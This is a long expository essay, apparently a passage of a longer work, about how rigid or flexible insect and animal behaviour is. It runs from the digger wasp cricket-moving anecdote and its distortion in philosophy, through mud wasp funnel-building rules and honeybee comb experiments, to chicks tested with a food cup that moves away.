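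Mittelstaedt then glued some mantises' heads at an angle, leaving the nerves intact. The bristles still registered the angle, so the mantises should have hit their prey if they simply added the two signals, but they missed on the side opposite to the forced turn. This ruled out simple addition, which cutting the nerves alone could not do. Mittelstaedt concluded that the bristles help to control the neck muscles, and that the mantis aims its strike by how much effort it has put into turning its head.

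If the goose turned out to control the pressure on its bill, the forward pull would move up to the lowest grade of adjustment, alongside the steering. It would rank no higher, because the goose would be correcting a sensation on its bill, which doesn't require any idea of an egg back in the nest.

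## The digger wasp and the moved cricket

When an egg slips away from a goose's bill, the goose returns to the nest and then repeats the whole movement. An experimenter can make a digger wasp repeat herself in a similar way. Philosophers and computer scientists have often used her repetition as an example of how little an insect understands.

Digger wasps are mostly solitary. A female digs a burrow in soil or sand, catches an insect, paralyzes it with a sting, and lays an egg on it. The insect stays alive, so the grub has fresh food when it hatches. Wasps of the genus *Sphex* hunt crickets and their relatives, while those of *Ammophila* mostly hunt caterpillars.

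The best-known version of the story comes from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in as if to see that all is well, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in alone again. Wooldridge wrote that on one occasion this happened forty times. He compared the routine to subroutines in a computer's permanent memory, which run whenever the input meets certain conditions.

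The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted the passage in 1973 and kept returning to it for thirty years. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982, where he coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Both were mainly interested in what the wasp might imply about human minds. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013), by another philosopher, traced the anecdote back through the scientific literature and found that the results had been mixed from the start.

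### Fabre's colonies

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre invented the test and published it in 1879. He worked with the yellow-winged *Sphex*, whose females dig separate burrows close together. He moved one wasp's cricket each time she went underground, and did so forty times before he lost patience. Every other wasp he tried in that colony was just as persistent, and so was the next generation when he returned a year later.

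Fabre then tried a second colony some distance away. After two or three moves, a wasp there straddled the cricket, took it by the antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day he went to a third place, where the trick fooled the wasps every time.

Fabre concluded that most of the wasps persist and the others are an exception. But he had visited only three colonies of this species, and the wasps had persisted in two of them. Testing many wasps in one colony adds little evidence about the species if neighbours are closely related, as Fabre believed they were, or if they all cope with the same soil and parasites. Keijzer notes that Fabre opposed Darwin and held that God had created each species along with its behaviour, so a wasp that changed her routine did not suit his general view.

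Fabre found the same persistence in a *Sphex* that hunts locusts. In *More Hunting Wasps*, he describes it in a wasp of the genus *Tachytes*, which went down into her burrow alone however often he pulled back her prey. In all these trials the experimenter gave up before the wasp did, so they can't show that she would never have stopped.

### Wasps that broke off

George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who admired Fabre's work but disagreed with his conclusions, repeated the test with a single female of *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which hunts grasshoppers. On the first day they let her store a grasshopper undisturbed, to learn her normal method. On the second day she went down alone again after each of the first four moves, then took the grasshopper by the head and backed into the burrow with it. On the third day she again took the grasshopper in after four moves, this time entering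 head first. On the fourth day she ran inside seven times before she dragged it in.

The Peckhams attributed the change to intelligence. However, if the wasp had learned that the extra visits were useless, she should have given them up sooner each day, but on the last day she took longer. A simpler possibility is that her urge to go down weakens when triggered many times in quick succession and recovers overnight. She would then stop repeating the visits without having learned anything about grasshoppers or burrows.

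In the 1930s the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends tried the test on *Ammophila campestris*. This wasp puts her caterpillar down beside the burrow, digs, goes in head first, backs out and turns round above ground. She stands with her abdomen over the hole, grabs the caterpillar and pulls it in after her. Baerends could get her to repeat this up to twenty times by moving the caterpillar. Eventually she dragged it in without first digging or entering the burrow, letting go of it only long enough to turn round.

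Walter Teschner reported in 1959 that he had confirmed the maximum of twenty for this species, but that a relative, *Ammophila sabulosa*, stopped after three or four. He also tested one wasp of the related genus *Podalonia*. She repeated the visit fifteen times and then came up so fast that she had the caterpillar before Teschner could move it again.

According to Keijzer, Jane Brockmann carried out the most thorough version of the test in a five-year study of *Sphex ichneumoneus*, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps. Around each burrow she marked sixteen positions, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres from the entrance in four directions at right angles. One was the spot where the wasp had left the prey. Brockmann moved the prey to each of the other fifteen in random order, then returned it to the original spot.

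Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop by drawing the prey in from one of the other positions. Five gave up searching for the missing prey, and four did not finish the series for other reasons. Brockmann later retested fourteen wasps; four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

The wasps always drew the prey in once it was back in its usual place, even when a wasp had just made fifteen apparently pointless visits. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on fixed action patterns, explains Fabre's result with two rules. Only the sight of prey within reach of the entrance sets off the pull. If the prey is further away, the wasp fetches it and then goes down into the burrow. A wasp following these rules needs no record of earlier visits, and would get stuck only if something kept moving her prey.

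Those rules don't explain why ten of Brockmann's wasps broke out. Suppose that each time a wasp finds her prey displaced, there is a small chance *p* that she will drag it straight in. The chance that she is still repeating the visit after *n* moves is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

Of the 22 wasps that either broke the loop or finished the series, 12 lasted through all fifteen moves. If a wasp has the same chance *p* of breaking the loop at each move, then (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 12/22, and *p* is about 0.04. A wasp with that chance would still be in the loop after forty moves about one time in five. Fabre's wasp might therefore have been no more rigid than many of Brockmann's, and just not have broken the loop yet.

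This model is too simple, because it gives every wasp the same chance. The Peckhams' wasp was the same species as Brockmann's wasps, but with a *p* of 0.04 she would have had only about one chance in a hundred of breaking out so early on all three days. Individual wasps probably differ, as Fabre's colonies also suggest. The model would also be wrong if the urge to go down weakens with each visit, since *p* would then rise. Recording the move at which each wasp broke out would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if the same wasps were tested several times.

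### Reasons for going down again

The wasp may have practical reasons for repeating the visit, though it looks stupid because she has only just been inside. Teschner found that some *Ammophila sabulosa* females used the burrow to turn round. They went in head first and came out facing the caterpillar, ready to grab it. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to turn at the entrance instead, which she does not normally do.

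Turning can't be the whole explanation, though. Other *sabulosa* females that turned above ground still repeated the visit three or four times, and Baerends's wasps, which also turned there, repeated it up to twenty times.

The wasp may also go in because of parasites. Fabre himself suspected that she was driving out intruders. He once saw a *Tachytes* wasp sealing a burrow that apparently belonged to a *Sphex*, while the *Sphex* chased her in vain. The burrow is unguarded again each time the wasp leaves to fetch her prey.

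According to Brockmann, prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, and the repeated visits are almost certainly an adaptation to this danger. Clearing the tunnel first takes little time, while the wasp could lose both the prey and the burrow if a grasshopper gets jammed.

These explanations have something in common that makes the repetition look less foolish. Let *q* be the chance that something has gone wrong in the burrow since the last visit, *L* the loss if the wasp then pulls her prey in without checking, and *c* the cost of a visit. Another visit is worth making when

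qL > c

This condition does not depend on how many visits she has already made. If leaving the burrow to fetch the prey creates the same small risk each time, the fortieth visit is as worthwhile as the second. A person in the wasp's position would still stop, because they would notice that the cricket moved every time they went into the burrow.

The condition explains why natural selection might favour repeated visits, but it does not show that a wasp goes down to check the tunnel. An experimenter could test this by letting the wasp make several visits and then putting a pebble in the tunnel. If she removed the pebble before bringing in the prey, even the tenth visit would be a real inspection. If she instead came up and pulled the cricket against the pebble, the visit would be just a step in her routine.

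Another of Fabre's experiments is better evidence of rigidity, because it is hard to find a practical reason for what the wasp did. The Languedocian *Sphex* drags a large bush-cricket home by its antennae. When Fabre cut the antennae short, the wasp took hold of the stumps. When he cut off the stumps, she used one of the palps, the small feelers beside the mouth. When he removed the palps too, she tried to bite the smooth, round head, which was too big for her jaws. She never tried a leg, even when Fabre held one under her jaws. He left her alone for two hours, and when he came back she had gone, leaving the burrow open and the bush-cricket beside it.

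Fabre tried this on only one wasp, and his interference may have upset her. Still, the experiment shows that she could switch from one handle to another as long as it was attached to the front of the head, which is the second grade of adjustment. Dragging her prey by a leg would have worked nearly as well, but apparently she could not switch to that.

A wasp can also improvise. On steep sand, caterpillars often slide away from the entrance, so wasps that nest there face a natural version of the cricket test. Keijzer retells Teschner's account of wasp number 91, which brought her caterpillar up to the hole six times and lost it each time she turned round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned. This looks like change through trial and error, the third grade. The evidence would be much stronger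 if she had used the new grip from the start with her next caterpillar.

### How the exceptions disappeared

Fabre reported his exceptions alongside his main result, and the Peckhams' result was also well known. In *The Science of Life* (1931), H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each setting the next one going. In the same paragraph, they added that the Peckhams' American wasp was less automatic and finally dragged her prey straight in.

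Wooldridge listed this book among his references, and Keijzer shows that he told the story in much the same way. But he left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name, which made the original hard to find. His readers were interested in computers and brains, and few would have known the literature on wasps. For most later writers on the mind, his paragraph was the only source.

Later writers made the claim more general. Fabre had described some colonies of one species, but Wooldridge described "the wasp", and by 2003 the philosopher Matthew Elton was writing that an experimenter could trick all *Sphex* wasps. NC State University's page does mention that some wasps of a related species drag the prey in or abandon the nest. However, it applies Fabre's words to the Languedocian *Sphex*, when he was writing about the yellow-winged one, and replaces his cricket with a grasshopper.

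Some writers kept the example after hearing of the doubts. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used it in 2007 to illustrate the difference between cognitive and noncognitive information, and added in a footnote that the idea was clear enough even if the example failed. That is a fair defence of an illustration, since an imaginary wasp could illustrate the same distinction. But many writers have used the wasp as evidence of how real insects behave, and that use depends on an accurate account of what the wasps did.

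Keijzer offers two explanations for the story's appeal. One is that it suits opposite views of the mind. People who think that minds are not material can use the wasp to show that clever behaviour may be mere instinct, quite unlike human thought. Those who think that minds are mechanisms can use it to show that a mechanism is enough to produce clever behaviour, and then say the same about people. The story is useful to both sides, so neither has much reason to look for wasps that broke off the routine.

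His other explanation is psychological. People see some simple moving shapes as alive, but Barrett and Johnson found in 2003 that this impression tended to disappear when viewers controlled the display themselves. In the story, the wasp seems to be an agent until the experimenter takes control of her, and then she suddenly seems to be a machine. Keijzer suggests that this switch makes the anecdote so striking.

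This second idea is a guess, but psychologists could test it by giving people two versions of the story with the same number of repetitions. In one, an experimenter moves the cricket, and in the other, the cricket keeps rolling down a slope. If Keijzer is right, readers should find the wasp more machine-like in the version with the experimenter, although the wasp does the same things in both.

### A wasp with nine nests

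Baerends's own research gives a very different impression of the wasp that repeated her visit twenty times. A female of this species looks after several nests at once, and each nest goes through three phases. In the first, she digs the burrow, puts in one caterpillar, lays an egg and closes the entrance. In the second, a day or more later, she enters without prey and later brings one or two more caterpillars. In the third, she again enters without prey, then brings three or more caterpillars and seals the nest for good. Between these phases she works on other nests.

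Baerends and his wife replaced natural burrows with plaster ones that they could open to count the caterpillars and change what was inside. After a visit without prey, the wasp adjusted how much food she brought according to what she had found. The effect lasted for the rest of the day and into the next. These visits were therefore inspections, and the wasp remembered the result while she was busy elsewhere.

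Entomologists now call this species *Ammophila pubescens*. Jeremy Field of the University of Exeter led a study of it on heathland in Surrey, published as *Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild* (Field, Savill and Foster, 2025). Neuroscience News reproduces the abstract in *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*. A mother can keep track of up to nine nests at a time, in bare sand where hundreds of other females' nests may lie among her own. Mothers took only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries, about 19, to another female's nest.

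The wasps did not seem to recognise their nests by the plugs of soil and stones that closed them. The science magazine Cosmos reports that when the researchers replaced these with plugs made by other females, the owners always found their nests without hesitating. They probably learn where the entrance lies in relation to nearby landmarks. Niko Tinbergen had shown this in another digger wasp, in an experiment that Macmillan describes in a biology textbook. He put a ring of pine cones round a nest and moved the ring while the wasp was out hunting. She came back to the middle of the ring, where there was no nest.

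A failure under changed conditions can be evidence of learning. In Tinbergen's experiment, the wasp went to the wrong place because she had learned where the pine cones were, and an animal that had learned nothing would not have made that mistake. Someone who saw only the end of the experiment might take it for another case of blind routine.

Field's wasps also generally fed their offspring in order of age, which makes it less likely that any will starve. According to Cosmos, they chose the eldest one's nest in 81 per cent of cases. When a mother found a dead larva, she laid a new egg there and put that nest last in the feeding order. Mothers made more mistakes when they had more offspring or when a death had changed the order, according to the University of Exeter.

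In another part of the study, the researchers swapped the first caterpillar for a larger one. Mothers then waited longer before bringing more food, and started new nests in the meantime. According to the abstract, the mothers checked the larva's needs again and did not rely on memory of the first meal. They did rely on memory where opening the nest to check would have exposed the larva to parasites. Press reports instead described the mothers' response to the swap as a sign that wasps remember what they have fed each larva.

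Field says nobody yet knows how the wasps manage this. People would do it by thinking back over what they had done, but a wasp might use something simpler. If her memory of each nest faded steadily from the day she laid the egg, she could feed her young in order of age by going to the nest she remembered most faintly. A nest with a new egg would automatically move to the back of the queue. Mistakes would become more common with more nests, because some memories would be almost equally faint.

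The newest experiments on this species test how a visit to the nest changes what the wasp does next. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered females a paralysed caterpillar at different points in the nesting cycle. Twenty-two of the 25 wasps about to inspect a nest refused it, while 21 of the 25 that had just finished inspecting, often less than a minute later, took it.

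Oi and colleagues conclude that whether a wasp accepts prey depends on what it learns inside the nest. Their result alone does not prove this, because they did not alter the nests' contents. Simply going through the inspection might make a wasp ready to accept prey, as the next step in a fixed sequence. Baerends's plaster nests are better evidence, because the wasp's behaviour changed when the contents did.

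Some other responses in the 2026 study look like fixed steps. Every wasp that was just starting to dig a nest rejected the caterpillar it was offered, but 30 of 33 that had finished digging accepted one and laid an egg on it. A person would probably have kept the early caterpillar for later. The wasp may have a good reason not to, since ants or other wasps might take prey left out while it dug.

There is other evidence against careful planning in digger wasps in general. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, a 2025 review, describes a related solitary wasp whose mothers seemed to give each offspring a fixed amount of food and did not compensate for changes in the food already there. Reinhard described a more wasteful case in 1929. Three wasps whose burrows in a greenhouse wall had been plugged kept bringing katydids home and dropping them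 at the blocked entrances, leaving 252 in a heap on the floor.

Even so, *Ammophila pubescens* can repeat one small step up to twenty times and also manage a changing schedule for as many as nine nests. Baerends explained this kind of contrast by supposing that a wasp's behaviour is organised in levels, and that at each level an internal state makes a certain set of actions available. The state for drawing in a caterpillar is near the bottom and offers few alternatives. Deciding which nest to visit belongs to a higher level, where the wasp has more options and can use what she remembers.

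The flexible scheduling goes beyond correcting a movement, because it uses stored information about particular nests. It does not show goal-directed action, the fourth grade, because a wasp could inherit a rule for turning her memories of nests into visits without knowing that the visits keep the larvae alive. To test for goal-directed action, an experimenter would have to change what a visit achieves, or how much the wasp wants the result, and see whether she adjusts her visits.

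Baerends's levels describe where the wasp's behavior is flexible, and natural selection may explain why. A mother with several nests has to choose between them throughout the season, and her offspring may starve if she chooses badly. She may rarely lose the same caterpillar several times in a row on level ground, but this happens often on steep sand. If selection is the explanation, wasps from populations that have long nested on slopes should break out of the loop sooner than wasps of the same species from flat ground.

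## Wasps and bees whose building work is disturbed

When Fabre moved the digger wasp's cricket, he could only guess why she went back down her burrow. An experimenter can more easily find out what a wasp is responding to if she builds something, by altering the structure while she is away and watching where she puts her next load of material. Andrew Smith (1978) did this with an Australian wasp of the genus *Paralastor* in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*. He knew of only one small population, beside a farm dam in New South Wales, so he often had just three or four wasps for an experiment.

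The female digs a hole about 8 cm deep, lines it with mud and builds a mud funnel over the entrance. The funnel rises from the ground, bends over and ends in a bell that opens downwards. Its inside is so smooth that the small parasitic wasps Smith saw trying to get in always fell out. The female is large enough to reach the neck without gripping the bell. Once she has stocked the nest with caterpillars and sealed it, she destroys the funnel.

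### A funnel built by rules

The wasp builds the funnel in five stages, and the condition that ends one stage also starts the next.

| Stage | What the wasp does | State of the funnel when she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | Adds mud evenly round the rim, so the tube grows straight | About 3 cm long |
| Curve | Adds more mud to one side, so the tube bends over | Opening tilted about 20° from the horizontal |
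| Flange | Splays the rim outwards evenly | About 2 cm across |
| Lopsided flange | Widens the flange on the side nearest the stem | Longer in one direction |
| Bell | Builds downwards from the edge of the flange | Bell about 18 mm deep |

Smith tested what makes the wasp stop building the stem and the curve, and supposed that the later stages also depend on proportions the wasp can measure. To test the stem, he measured four nearly finished funnels, broke them off, and let the wasps rebuild to about 20 mm. He then packed 15 mm of muddy soil round each stem, leaving only a few millimetres showing. The wasps added another 20 mm, and he buried the stems again. All four wasps finished with funnels within 4 mm of their original height above the ground, although they had built roughly twice the usual length of stem.

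A wasp that counted pellets or worked for a set time would have stopped much too low, so these wasps must have been responding to the stem's height above the ground. Each wasp also seemed to have her own standard height. Smith chose four funnels between 25 and 44 mm high and broke each off twice, and both times every wasp rebuilt hers to within 4 mm of its original height.

Once a wasp had started the curve, the height of the stem no longer affected what she did. Smith added 15 mm of soil to one nest just after the wasp started the curve, 20 mm to two nests when the curve was half finished, and 30 mm to a fourth when it was almost complete. All four wasps carried on as though the ground had not risen, and each bell ran into the soil before it was finished.

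At that stage, the angle of the opening mattered. Smith took three funnels on which the wasps had just begun the flange, broke them back to the end of the curve, and reattached them at a tilt so that the opening was vertical. All three wasps extended the curve until the opening was back at about 20° and only then began the flange again.

Smith proposed that before adding each pellet, the wasp checks for the condition that starts the next stage. If she finds it, she moves on. If not, she checks for the condition that started the current stage, and carries on if it is still there. If that is missing too, she inspects the whole funnel until she finds a condition she can respond to. Smith inferred these inspections partly from other wasps, including the *Ammophila* that Baerends studied, and did not see them in *Paralastor*.

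Someone following a knitting pattern works in much the same way. The instructions might be to knit until the piece measures 30 cm and then decrease until ten stitches remain. Each instruction refers only to the piece in their hands, so they can finish a sleeve without knowing it is a sleeve. They can also put the knitting down for a month, or take over someone else's, because the piece shows how much has been done.

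Smith's wasps could both repeat and skip stages of building. He broke back twelve almost finished funnels, three to the lopsided flange, three to the curve and six to the stem. All twelve wasps rebuilt, and one did so after seven breakages without slowing down. He also gave almost complete funnels from other nests to four wasps that had barely started their own. Three finished the new funnel. The fourth destroyed it and closed her empty nest, probably because Smith had attached the funnel badly and it half blocked the entrance. If finishing one action simply set off the next, the wasps could not have skipped or repeated stages like this.

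Some changes to the funnel matched more than one rule. Smith cut down five stems and moulded the ends into a curve much lower than usual. Three wasps treated this as the real curve and built unusually low funnels. The other two kept extending the stem at the new angle until it reached the usual length.

The zoologist W. H. Thorpe proposed instead that a wasp compares her nest with an inherited image of the finished one. The experiments with soil are evidence against this. A wasp with such an image should have noticed that her funnel was now too close to the ground, and she could have torn it down and started again, since these wasps do destroy funnels. Thorpe could reply that the image covers only the part she is working on, but a set of such images, one for each stage, would be hard to tell apart from Smith's rules.

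### Holes and second funnels

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that honeybees and some spiders have beliefs and desires, and he uses this wasp as a contrasting case. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he calls its building "entirely rigid" and says that the wasp cannot make even a minor repair, or adjust when an experimenter buries the tower. He cites a popular book by James and Carol Gould and does not cite Smith.

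Smith's results contradict the claim about repairs. He made holes in the funnels of thirteen wasps, and nine of them mended the damage:

- Four wasps lost a piece from the front of the bell just before it was finished. They began repairs at once and built the gap up with strips of mud.
- Four had a hole in the neck of the funnel just after they had finished the flange. They examined it with their antennae and filled it from the inside with several pellets.
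- Five had a hole in the neck when the funnel was almost complete. One of these had an unusually narrow funnel, so she could brace her legs against the inside of the bell and fill the hole. The other four could reach it for only a few seconds before they lost their grip. Each of them began a second funnel on top of the first, starting from the hole.

Carruthers is right about burial only for wasps that had already started building the curve. During the stem stage, all four wasps rebuilt the lost height twice.

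Smith thought the wasps built second funnels by following the same rules they used for the first. A wasp that can't mend the hole from inside eventually adds mud to its edge from outside. The hole then resembles the one in the ground where she started the first stem, so she builds another stem, then a curve and a bell.

The hole gave parasites a way in, and the smooth bell of the second funnel might have kept them out. But plugging the hole with a few pellets would have been far less work, and these wasps already plug holes when they seal a finished nest. A wasp that understood what was wrong with her funnel would probably have used a plug.

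Smith's explanation doesn't easily account for the delays before the four wasps started building. One began after about ten minutes in her nest and another within 20 minutes, but the third took up to 7 hours and the fourth 20 hours. In the meantime they went in and out, forwards and backwards, and examined the nest and its surroundings. If the hole had been an ordinary trigger for building a stem, they should have started straight away. Perhaps it was a weak trigger that took effect only after the wasps had repeatedly failed to reach the hole from inside.

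*Ordering and topological defects in social wasps' nests* (2023) maintains that detecting errors and working round new obstructions require cognitive abilities beyond simple algorithms. But Smith suggested that particular kinds of damage trigger repair behaviour separate from normal building. If so, the repairs would be a switch between built-in alternatives, the second grade of adjustment. Some wasps also seem to learn. Gallo and Chittka (2018), in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, mention an experiment in which paper wasps mended holes faster and with better technique the more often they had to do it. Smith did not report whether his wasps improved.

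### The comb that turned before it reached the glass

Smith packed soil round the curve, in the path of the bell, and none of the four wasps changed course before reaching it. Honeybees may change course in advance, judging by experiments that the Swiss naturalist François Huber described in 1814. Gallo and Chittka drew attention to these experiments again in their review because they thought the bees might have been planning.

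Honeybee comb is a sheet of wax with six-sided cells on both faces, and bees usually build it downwards from the roof of a cavity. Huber found that they avoid attaching comb to glass when they can. When he gave them a glass roof, they built upwards from the floor. When the roof and the floor were both glass, they started from a side wall and built across the hive.

While one of these sideways combs was still growing, Huber covered the wall ahead of it with glass. He expected the bees to attach the comb to the glass anyway and strengthen the joint later. Instead, they turned the comb at a right angle before it reached the glass and attached it to a wooden wall. He repeated this with the glass in different positions, and the bees changed the comb's direction each time.

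Gallo and Chittka estimate that when Huber put the glass in, the comb was at least 5 cm away from it, and that the bees would have needed at least half a day to build that far. They don't say how many colonies or trials there were, and they call for someone to repeat the experiment.

The cells on the outside of the bend were two to three times as wide as those on the inside. Huber was amazed that bees working on opposite faces could coordinate this, but simple geometry may explain it. Suppose the middle of the sheet bends with radius *r*, the cells on each side have depth *d*, and both faces keep the same number of rows. The ratio of the outer width to the inner width at the mouths of the cells is then

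(*r* + *d*) / (*r* − *d*)

This ratio is 2 when *r* is three times *d*, and 3 when *r* is twice *d*. So a fairly tight bend is enough to produce the difference Huber saw, and the bees would not have needed a separate plan for cell size.

Gallo and Chittka consider two explanations for the turn. One is that the bees had learned from the glass roof and floor that wax sticks badly to glass, so they turned towards a better surface when they saw more glass ahead. This would be little more than learned avoidance combined with ordinary building routines.

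They doubt this explanation, partly because bees have poor eyesight and the new glass had wood behind it, so the bees could have seen it only by its faint reflections. Many of the builders would also have had their heads in cells or been facing the wrong way. Because comb grows slowly, the glass would not have loomed as an obstacle does in front of a flying bird.

The other explanation is that the bees worked out where the comb would arrive if they kept building straight, found that the surface there was unsuitable, and chose a better place to aim for. Gallo and Chittka think the group must at some level have worked this out. They suggest that scouts might have felt the far wall and somehow passed on what they found.

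However, a structure can turn towards a good surface without anyone predicting where it would otherwise have gone, much as a houseplant bends towards a window. Bees that are building comb hang together in chains, and four or five bees end to end could span 5 cm. If the bees at the far end slipped on the glass but could grip the wood to the side, more builders might gather on that side and the comb might follow them. Huber noticed that the comb turned away from surfaces too smooth for bees to cluster on. Nobody has shown that chains steer comb, but if they do, local rules might work over 5 cm.

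Gallo and Chittka also argue that bees can't have evolved a response to glass, since they never encountered it in hollow trees. But bees could have evolved a response to surfaces that are hard to grip, and glass would trigger it, just as the spinal frog's wiping copes with unfamiliar leg positions.

### What later comb experiments add

Another argument for planning is that bees cope with many situations. Gallo and Chittka point out that bees would need a very large number of built-in routines if each situation required its own, and that a general ability to foresee results might be simpler. The argument is weaker if a few rules can cover many situations, and most of the later experiments suggest that they can.

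Some of the variety appears in normal comb. Bees build larger cells for drones than for workers, and they often have to join sheets that don't line up. In 2021 Michael Smith and colleagues published a study of these irregular places. According to the American Bee Journal, they gave wooden frames to twelve colonies. They measured more than 12,000 cells and found that bees built intermediate-sized cells between the worker and drone cells, as though preparing for the larger ones.

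Gallo and Chittka (2021), in *Stigmergy versus behavioral flexibility and planning in honeybee comb construction*, show how bees could build intermediate cells without any preparation. If worker cells already form three sides of a new cell and a bee adds three sides of drone length, the new cell will be intermediate in size. They suggest that bees follow rules for building single walls and have no routines for whole cells. If so, bees would produce five-sided or seven-sided cells when the existing walls are out of line.

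In stigmergy, builders coordinate through the work itself, each responding to what is already there, whoever put it there. In *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees*, Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2023) tested this by pressing pits about a quarter of a millimetre deep into some wax sheets and attaching low V-shaped ridges to others. The bees placed new cells to match the pits and built walls where the ridges ended. Natural comb has similar hollows at its growing edge, between partly built cells.

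A newer study explains the angles. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2026), in *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space*, proposed that neighbouring cells end up sharing the space around a corner equally. If the space available is *A* degrees and *n* cells meet there, each gets

*A* / *n*

Where three cells meet in the open, each gets an angle of 360/3 = 120°, the usual angle in honeycomb. Where two cells meet against a straight barrier, each should get 180/2 = 90°. Gallo and colleagues attached wax barriers to the sheets and measured the larger of the two angles at each corner. It averaged 95° for 73 pairs of cells built against the wax, and 94° for 72 pairs against the wooden frame. As the bees wore the wax away and built a third cell on the other side, the average rose to 124° across 75 corners. So the bees were not following a rule to build at 120°. The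 researchers conclude that the hexagonal pattern needs no complex cognition, though they did not test how bees respond to a distant obstacle.

Shima, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Honeybee adaptability to square comb foundation*, gave one colony wax sheets marked with squares. When the squares were 2.4 or 4 mm wide, the bees tore down the ridges and built normal hexagonal cells. When the squares were 6 mm wide, close to the width of a normal cell, the bees built on top of them, producing rounded cells with many unusable gaps between them. The bees seem to respond to whether each cell is roughly the right width rather than work towards an image of good comb, since they could have torn down the large squares too.

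Bees also have several ways of dealing with cells of the wrong size. In *Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes*, Gharooni-Fard, Kavaraganahalli Prasanna and colleagues (2025) gave bees 3D-printed bases. The bees sometimes merged cells that were too small, built at a tilt on cells up to twice the normal size, and built in layers on cells three times the normal size. The researchers note that this variety might suggest planning, but that finding out would require experiments designed to test it.

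An experiment at MIT comes closest to Huber's result. *Home sweet home*, by the university's Mediated Matter Group, describes how the researchers let bees build in clear boxes and turned the boxes from time to time. Bees normally build in the direction of gravity, so each turn redirected the work, and the comb came out strongly curved. The group says this recreates the effect of Huber's glass. The experiment shows that bees can build curved comb by responding to a force acting on them at the time. But gravity acts on every bee at the edge of the comb, whereas Huber's glass was some distance away, so the experiment doesn't explain how the glass affected his bees.

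### Testing whether bees look ahead

The first step would be to repeat Huber's experiment in the dark with several colonies, filmed by infrared cameras. Some trials should use a sheet of wood instead of glass, to check whether the disturbance alone makes the comb turn. The cameras would show whether chains of bees touch the far wall before the comb bends. If the comb still turned when the wall was too far away for any chain to reach, that would count against the explanation based on footing.

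One could test whether the bees had learned to avoid glass by coating the glass in some hives so that wax stuck to it well, and then seeing whether those colonies built straight towards new glass that looked and felt the same. If they did, experience must matter, but both of Gallo and Chittka's explanations allow for that, so the test would not settle whether the bees plan.

A better test would make looking ahead and avoiding glass lead to different choices. Suppose a comb is heading for a glass wall and could turn left or right. Both side walls have equal amounts of wood and glass in vertical strips, and both are too far away for chains of bees to reach. The comb would run into a strip of glass if it turned left and a strip of wood if it turned right. The experimenter would swap the sides for half of the colonies and let the bees walk over all the walls beforehand.

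At the first turn, bees that simply avoid nearby glass have no reason to prefer either side. They might turn toward the glass strip and correct the comb as it came close. Bees that take account of where the comb will end up should choose the wooden strip. If nine or more of ten colonies did so, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). Only the first turn in each colony should count, because learning might affect later ones.

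Someone who favours local rules could explain any result by adding another rule afterwards. To prevent this, researchers should write the rules down beforehand, based on what bees do with pits, barriers and rotated boxes, and run them in a computer simulation of the new hive. If the simulated comb also turned towards the wooden strip, the bees' choice would not be evidence of looking ahead. If the simulated comb turned left as often as right and the real bees' comb did not, the rules would be incomplete, and anticipation would be a serious candidate explanation.

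## Chicks and rats whose learned actions stop paying

Wasps and bees build mostly by inherited rules, so altering a nest reveals more about those rules than about what the insect has learned. When an animal has learned how to get food, a psychologist can instead change what its action does, so that the food moves away as the animal walks towards it. The psychologist can also change how much the animal wants the food, since an animal can come to hate food it used to work for.

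### The food cup that moved with the chick

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tried the first change on forty hungry chicks to test William Powers's control theory, which offers an alternative account of the goose's pull. Hershberger reasoned that if the theory is right, an animal should be helpless in a world where its usual way of approaching a goal increases the distance to it. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Alice, who has to walk away from things to approach them in the looking-glass world.

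The chicks had hardly walked anywhere before. They lived in small cages inside a dark box, with the light on for five minutes an hour so that they could eat and drink. When they were four days old, Hershberger put each one next to a food cup in a long, narrow runway 20 times, until it ate straight away. He then tested each chick ten times a day for ten days. It started 7.6 cm from the cup and had a minute to reach it. After it succeeded four times in a row, Hershberger started it from further back.

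Light-sensitive cells followed the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For twenty chicks the cup moved half as far as the chick, and for the other twenty it moved twice as far. Half the chicks in each group saw only the cup move. The rest were inside a long bottomless box with the cup attached to its wall, so everything they could see moved with the cup.

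Suppose the cup is a distance *D* ahead and moves *k* times as far as the chick. If the chick takes a step of length *s* towards it, the gap becomes

*D* + *ks* − *s* = *D* + (*k* − 1)*s*

When *k* is ½, the cup moves half as far as the chick in the same direction, so a chick with the cup 20 cm ahead has to walk 40 cm to catch it. When *k* is 2, the cup moves twice as far as the chick, so each step towards it widens the gap by the length of the step. The chick can close the gap only by walking away, because the cup then follows it. If the chick turned its back on a cup 20 cm away and walked 20 cm, the cup would travel 40 cm and draw level.

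| What moved with the chick | Distance moved, compared with the chick | Trials in which the chick reached the cup | Success later in a normal runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | Twice as far | 22% | 97% |
| Cup alone | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Everything in view | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup alone | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

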